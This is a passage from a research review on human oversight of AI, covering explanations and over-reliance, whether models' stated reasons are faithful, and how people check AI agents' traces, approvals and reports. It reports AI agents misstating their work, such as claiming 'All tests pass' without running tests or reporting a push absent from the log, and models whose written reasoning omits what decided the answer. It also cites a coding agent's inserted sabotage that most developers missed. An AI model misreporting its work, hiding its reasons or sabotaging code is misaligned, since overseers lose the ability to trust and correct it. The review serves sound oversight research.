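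For one student, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation that told participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who received it, 87 per cent did not follow it. Some may have read it and refused, but there are other signs of quick reading. In 45 per cent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's prediction and explanation, and they spent about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in the case with the hidden instruction. Explanations are therefore unlikely to help when the person and the AI have made the same mistake.

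When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong. The text and bar chart made people more likely to switch. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read a text switched 77 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent for first choices to 72.3 per cent for final ones, but always following the AI would have given 73 per cent.

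A conversation might do better than a fixed explanation, because users could ask about whatever puzzled them. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people, who each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw no explanations. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, and a third got the same explanations through a chat with preset questions. A fourth used a chat that steered them back to the reasons for their first choice. The last group could type any question to a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4, which chose suitable explanations and put them into words.

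| | No explanation | Dashboard | Preset chat | Chat about own reasons | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Switched when wrong and the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Held firm when right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time in the study | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

Every kind of explanation made people much more likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and the GPT-4 chat had the largest effect. The researchers also asked people which features mattered most to their own decisions and compared the answers with the features that mattered most to the AI. Among the groups with explanations, the match was worst for people who used the GPT-4 chat, although they spent nearly three times as long in the study as people without explanations. Accuracy did not differ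 significantly between the groups. The difference in understanding between conversation and the dashboard was not significant either, although the researchers write in the paper's summary that conversation improved understanding.

Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations, so the figures for how often people stuck to their own answers are rough. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the study. Even so, the drop from 57 to 11 per cent is large, and a lack of time or engagement does not easily explain it.

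Everyone in both experiments first chose an answer without the AI, as in one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs, but many still abandoned right answers. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, found the same in an experiment on planning meals for people with diabetes. When the AI was wrong, people changed 94 of 203 initially right answers to wrong ones after seeing its suggestion but before seeing any explanation. The experiment then compared six kinds of support, with 18 people for each. It is poor evidence on which of them worked, because text explanations improved accuracy according to the paper's summary, but visual ones did according to its detailed results.

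Deciding before seeing the AI's output ensures that people have an opinion of their own, but it doesn't help them judge whose opinion is better when they disagree with the AI. They can't find out by checking a table of a student's grades or a loan application, because neither contains the answer.

### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

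Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers put less emphasis on these features and instead study how to divide the work between people and AI. They found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, possibly because people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

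The finding about explanations is an average over many tasks, and about 85 per cent of the results concerned choices from a fixed set of answers. If explanations help where they make checking easier and have no effect or do harm elsewhere, we would expect an average near zero. The analysis is good evidence against assuming that explanations will improve decisions whatever system they are added to, but it provides little evidence about cases where a highlighted sentence settles a factual question.

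In a newer analysis covering generative AI, the same researchers used AI agents to find and read the studies, and had combined results from 420 papers by October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). This time, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

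This apparent reversal may not be real, because the experiments being compared also differed in their tasks and participants, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. They report no similar benefit from explanations when the human-AI team is compared with the better of the person and the AI working alone. The larger gains may therefore only mean that explanations persuaded people to follow an AI that was better than they were.

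Fewer studies count over-reliance and under-reliance separately, and their results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 that met their criteria. The interventions tested, which included explanations, improved people's reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

### Whether the reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the AI produced the output. Methods such as LIME and SHAP only approximate this process, and written reasons may have no connection to it. In Bansal and colleagues' logic task, one of the researchers wrote the arguments for the AI's answers with the help of a test preparation book. These arguments swayed people towards the answers even though the AI had played no part in writing them.

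The reasons a language model writes for its own answers can be misleading. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in which models were given multiple-choice questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. When the models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are several generations old, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but they show that a model can write pages of reasoning and omit what decided the answer.

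Researchers can sometimes compare a model's stated reasons with its internal activity. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum while another calculated its last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

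That explanation was unfaithful, but a user could follow it and confirm that 95 is right. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the user can verify the answer. Faithfulness matters more when people use explanations to learn how a system behaves. A user who believed the model's account of carrying the 1 would expect it to make a schoolchild's mistakes and might look for errors in the wrong places. Faithfulness also matters when the system's real reason is the problem. If a system refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode but gives low income as the reason, the loan officer may confirm that the income is low and never discover the discrimination.

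Reading a model's internal activity could expose such a mismatch, but fully explaining how a model works has proved hard. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to practical problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in "Interpretability team priorities update", wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text was working better. Anthropic already builds monitors on such tools.

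These translations are explanations too, so they also may not reflect the real cause. A user would still have to read them and know what to do about a suspicious one. Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

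## Following AI agents through their work

An AI adviser gives one answer, which the user accepts or rejects, whereas an AI agent carries out a request through many steps on its own, such as opening web pages, editing files and running programs. It may make a crucial mistake partway through and still deliver a result that looks tidy. Its user, much like the operator of an automated plant, has to follow a process that something else is running.

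### What an agent shows its user

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people use Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that works in a web browser. The participants asked it how much a family with children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Magentic-UI starts with a plan, which the user can edit. While it works, it lists each action and the reason for it, and saves screenshots of the pages it visits. It asks for approval before doing anything it can't undo, and finishes with an answer and a summary of how it got there. Together these make up the agent's trace.

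The language model that chooses an agent's actions also writes the plan, the reasons and the summary in its trace. Only the screenshots and the log of actions come from the software around the model. This makes a trace a different kind of evidence from a cockpit display such as an altimeter, which measures height but has no part in flying the plane.

Few people could read all of this. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure of about 3,200 words for a single user task, which would take an average adult 13 minutes to read. It also cites measurements of coding agents that produce text six to nine times as fast as people read. An agent that wrote 40 tokens (word fragments) a second without stopping would produce seven and a half hours of reading every hour. Agents stop to wait for web pages and programs, but people also run several at once. Long and colleagues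 interviewed 14 developers who regularly do this, and the most common number was three at a time.

The tasks are also getting longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, proposed measuring AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the system completes half the time. METR's "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026) reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. An agent usually needs a great many steps for a task that would take a person more than three working days, although the time horizon does not measure the length of the agent's trace.

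Summarizing an agent's work gives operators less to read, but a summary may leave out the step that went wrong. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people who build multi-agent systems. One wanted full detail for developers hunting bugs and summaries for everyone else.

### Three studies of one agent's trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues began with 12 employees of a large technology firm, who each ran three tasks at the same time. On a question about an aquarium, 10 of 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three users noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right figure. In another task, the agent added two items to a shopping basket but the trace showed three, and the user believed the trace.

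Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or checked further only if it seemed odd. An estimated ticket price would not prompt such a check because it looks normal. The right answer was also sometimes unclear. The aquarium's prices vary by day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted to handle it in different ways.

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter versions of the trace by hand. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, judged nine finished answers, three with each design. Two of every three answers were wrong.

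| Design | What it contains | Right verdict when the agent was wrong | Right verdict when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, joined by arrows | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A short written account with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

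Each design had its own three questions, so the differences between designs may come from the questions. The reasons people gave are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable or logical. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a flowchart shows only that the plan is sensible. The checklist could show that the agent had failed to find something, and the list of assumptions showed choices it had made without asking the user. People liked the full original trace least but ranked it best for checking.

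The final interface combined the checklist with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one, and half the answers were wrong.

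The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations and shrinks it slightly to correct for a small sample:

*g* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) ÷ *s* × (1 − 3 ÷ (4*n* − 9))

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages, *s* is the standard deviation and *n* is the total number of observations. People who caught a wrong answer did so 41.2 seconds sooner with the new interface. The standard deviation was 61.7 seconds, which gives an effect size of −0.67. The correction changes this to −0.65, a medium effect.

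| | Old interface | New interface | *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to judge an answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time to judge a wrong answer, when people caught it | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence in a wrong answer, when people accepted it (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

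The small gain in accuracy amounts to 37 right verdicts out of 48 instead of 35. The published averages imply that the new interface didn't help people catch more mistakes, since they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra right verdicts came from correct answers that people had rejected with the old interface and accepted with the new one.

Twelve people are enough to show how users go wrong, but too few to measure an effect precisely. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium loss to a large gain, the interval for speed includes zero, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it. The rise in confidence does have a plausible cause. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick, giving any user who trusted the ticks a new reason to accept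 the mistake.

### Code that passes its checks

Software suits research on missed errors because experimenters can plant a defect and know what it is. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained a silent defect, which broke one requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the last two, the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. The experimenters had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

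Participants readily identified the visible failures because they had to pass the checks before moving on. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had made some effort to check. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Did the task | 71 |
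| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Tested something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by less targeted means. The largest drop-off was between checking at all and checking something relevant to the defect. In one task, the program was supposed to total a member's charges, but the defect made it ignore refunds. A charge of 50 and a refund of 50 should leave zero, but the program would give 50. Rerunning the supplied example or vaguely asking the agent to check its work would not reveal this. Participants had to think that refunds might be handled wrongly.

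Participants who knew Python better fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the defects in the easiest task and 8 per cent in the hardest, so the overall rate would change with a different set of defects.

Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the contrast is only tentative evidence. After participants learned halfway through how their first three solutions had done, their success with silent defects rose from 28 to 51 per cent, while their confidence barely changed. Practice may account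 for some of the improvement.

Real failures may be harder to spot than planted bugs, particularly if someone has hidden them. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94 per cent of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code.

### Approval requests and review afterwards

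Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also relied on automatic tests in their everyday work, using the results as guarantees that code was correct. The interviews covered four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. According to Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, the developers did little watching in practice and relied more on reviewing afterwards. That works for a draft document, but it is too late to stop an agent from deleting a folder.

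Approval requests are meant to prevent such harm by pausing the agent before it acts. But agents can ask so often that people stop reading the requests, which researchers call approval fatigue. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness rather than trust in the agent.

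Users can also reasonably skip reading a request. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and each takes ten seconds to read carefully. Even a reader who always caught the harmful one would spend 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, to catch it. Reading every request is worthwhile only if the harm would be worse for the user than losing that time. Damage to a company's customer database would be worse, but damage to a file with a backup probably would not.

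*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Missing or ineffective review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, and a few cases fell into both groups. In one typical prompt, the agent asked for permission to run a file called setup.py. The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Accident reports can't show how often approval prevents accidents, but they show that a prompt can include the exact command without explaining its effect.

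Users can turn on automatic approval and still oversee an agent. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code approved actions automatically more often than newcomers, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have found it more useful to step in when something looked wrong than to confirm every step, though this works only while they are watching the agent.

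Another approach is to ask users for approval less often. A sandbox is a closed area in which an agent can act freely without affecting anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent. Users could then give each remaining prompt more thought, but the figure doesn't show whether they caught more of the harmful requests. The sandbox must also have the right boundaries. Even then, several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents stay inside the permitted folder and still do more than they were asked to.

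Some agents ask for approval once, for a whole plan. This gives the user something meaningful to judge, provided the agent then follows the plan.

### Whether the summary matches the log

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared each agent's stated plan, the log of its actions and its final report to the developer, using a public collection of 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. On average, agents never carried out 28 per cent of their planned steps. This was not necessarily bad, since developers were no more likely to correct the code afterwards when an agent had departed further from its plan. But it means that approving a plan gives the user only loose control over what the agent does.

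On average, the final reports mentioned 9.4 per cent of the actions. A language model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. Reports on work that had gone well were only 1.6 percentage points more complete than reports on work that developers later corrected.

The figure of one in eleven is less bad than it sounds, because the researchers matched each claim in a report to at most one action. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, so the report could cover at most 7 per cent of the actions, however honest it was. Developers also do not need to hear about every file the agent opened.

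False claims would be a more serious problem, but the study doesn't show how common they are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model check claims against the log, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model found support for 66 of the claims and the human coder for 36, and the two agreed in only 56 per cent of cases. The researchers reported this failure openly and drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. The human coder's result is not an estimate for all claims either, because the sample contained only those that simple matching could not settle.

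One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any tests. The tests might have passed if it had run them, but a developer who treats passing tests as proof of correctness would have had only the agent's word. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such command.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports drift back towards the original plan. They turned each record into a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running a program, and calculated a "repair" score:

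repair = share of the report's sequence that fits the plan − share that fits the log

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it twice and stops, but reports all three planned steps. All three reported steps match the plan, but only two match the log, so the score is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33.

The median score was zero, but scores rose as agents departed further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55). Some of this rise results from how the score is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in the report that fits the plan also fits the log, so the score can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of drift than it looks. Still, in the sessions with the largest departures, reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work the agent did.

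### Drawing the trace as a diagram

If agents' own summaries are unreliable, designers can build a shorter account directly from the log. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, a tool that draws a coding agent's actions as a branching diagram, with failed actions in red. Users can click on an action for details, or go back to an earlier step and send the agent in another direction. In a test, 20 people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded sessions, half with the diagram and half with the agent's ordinary text log. With the diagram, they answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76 per cent and 100 seconds with the log.

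These are large gains, but the questions made the work easier than real oversight. Anyone asked which step caused a failure already knows that something failed. Users of an agent usually have to discover that for themselves, and the diagram would not mark a silent defect in red.

Wu and colleagues tested Trace2Flow, their tool for turning an agent's finished task into a diagram of its steps and the information passed from one to the next. Twenty people watched replays of an agent's work and judged whether it had completed the task, with or without the diagram. They judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it, a statistically significant difference. The diagram seemed to help more with some mistakes than with others.

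| Mistake | Right verdicts without the diagram | Right verdicts with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request sent two groups of news articles to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request left out an instruction to save non-fiction books separately | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read a list of old customer reviews but did not use it to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent took a fictional place in a job applicant's CV to be in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

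The first two mistakes changed the shape of the diagram, with an arrow to the wrong place or a missing branch. The mistake about the CV did not, because the agent took the right step but got the content wrong. To notice it, someone had to read the place name and doubt it.

Every session in this experiment contained a mistake, so a participant who distrusted everything would have been right every time, and the experiment can't show whether the diagram also made people reject good work. It does suggest that people need to compare sources. Participants who looked only at the final output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who checked several sources against one another were right in 17 of 23. But participants chose how to check, and those who already suspected a mistake may have checked more thoroughly.

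Better displays can also lead people to take on more work. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows which of several coding agents are working, stuck or waiting for an answer. In a test, 16 developers completed 63 per cent more tasks per unit of time with the dashboard and supervised one more agent at their busiest. They reported less effort in keeping track of the agents, but no significant gain in control or in success at redirecting them. Knowing that an agent has finished helps people start the next task, but not judge whether the finished work is right.

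### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Bainbridge's irony that automation erodes the skills people need when it fails. An overseer of agents must know the subject, keep track of a long process and stay sceptical. Someone who delegates the work gets less practice at all of these, and repeated approvals encourage quick, habitual judgements.

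They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, a tired overseer who approves any fluent plan rewards fluency. Even if nobody intends it, later versions of the agent may then produce smoother plans and more confident summaries, which are easier to approve without thinking.

The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from developers' own accounts of losing focus. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, frequent users of agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than other participants. But a single session with 36 people could easily miss a gradual decline. Programming skill also had a strong effect in the experiment, which suggests that losing it would matter.

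Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better tools, such as explanations, traces and logs, will solve this problem, and some of their own proposals are tools. But they reply that people rarely study explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no display fixes the fatigue of a long session. The results for Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final interface support the point about trust. Trace2Flow supports the objection, since a clearer record helped people find mistakes. However, such experiments test people for about an hour, which is too short to show how months of supervising agents would affect them.

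Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies for designers and employers. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together for review. Employers could plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether overseers catch them. They could also enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. Whoever reviews an agent's work should not gain from approving it.

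The paper argues for these proposals without testing them, but experiments bear on a few of them. Making people record their own view first is a form of cognitive forcing. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on single outputs but did not make people more accurate overall. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long people spend on reviews. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This makes review time look promising, though part of the difference must be the time it took to repair the code. Measures of heart rate, breathing and eye movements did not reliably show who was overseeing well.

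The closest evidence for planting errors is that participants improved after Dissanayake and colleagues told them how they had done. There are hints in their results that the extra care fades after a single success, in which case employers would have to plant errors often. Employers can also use planted errors to measure how many an overseer catches, because they know where the errors are. The measurement is rough with small numbers. If someone catches 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 per cent. The planted errors must also be as hard to see as real ones, and someone has to remove any that the overseer misses before they do damage.

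None of the agent experiments described here compared batched review with step-by-step review, or tested breaks and rotation. Sandboxes reduce the number of interruptions, as batching would, but fewer prompts are not evidence that the overseer is more alert. Testing breaks would require following overseers through whole working days, with real mistakes rare enough for the overseers to become bored.
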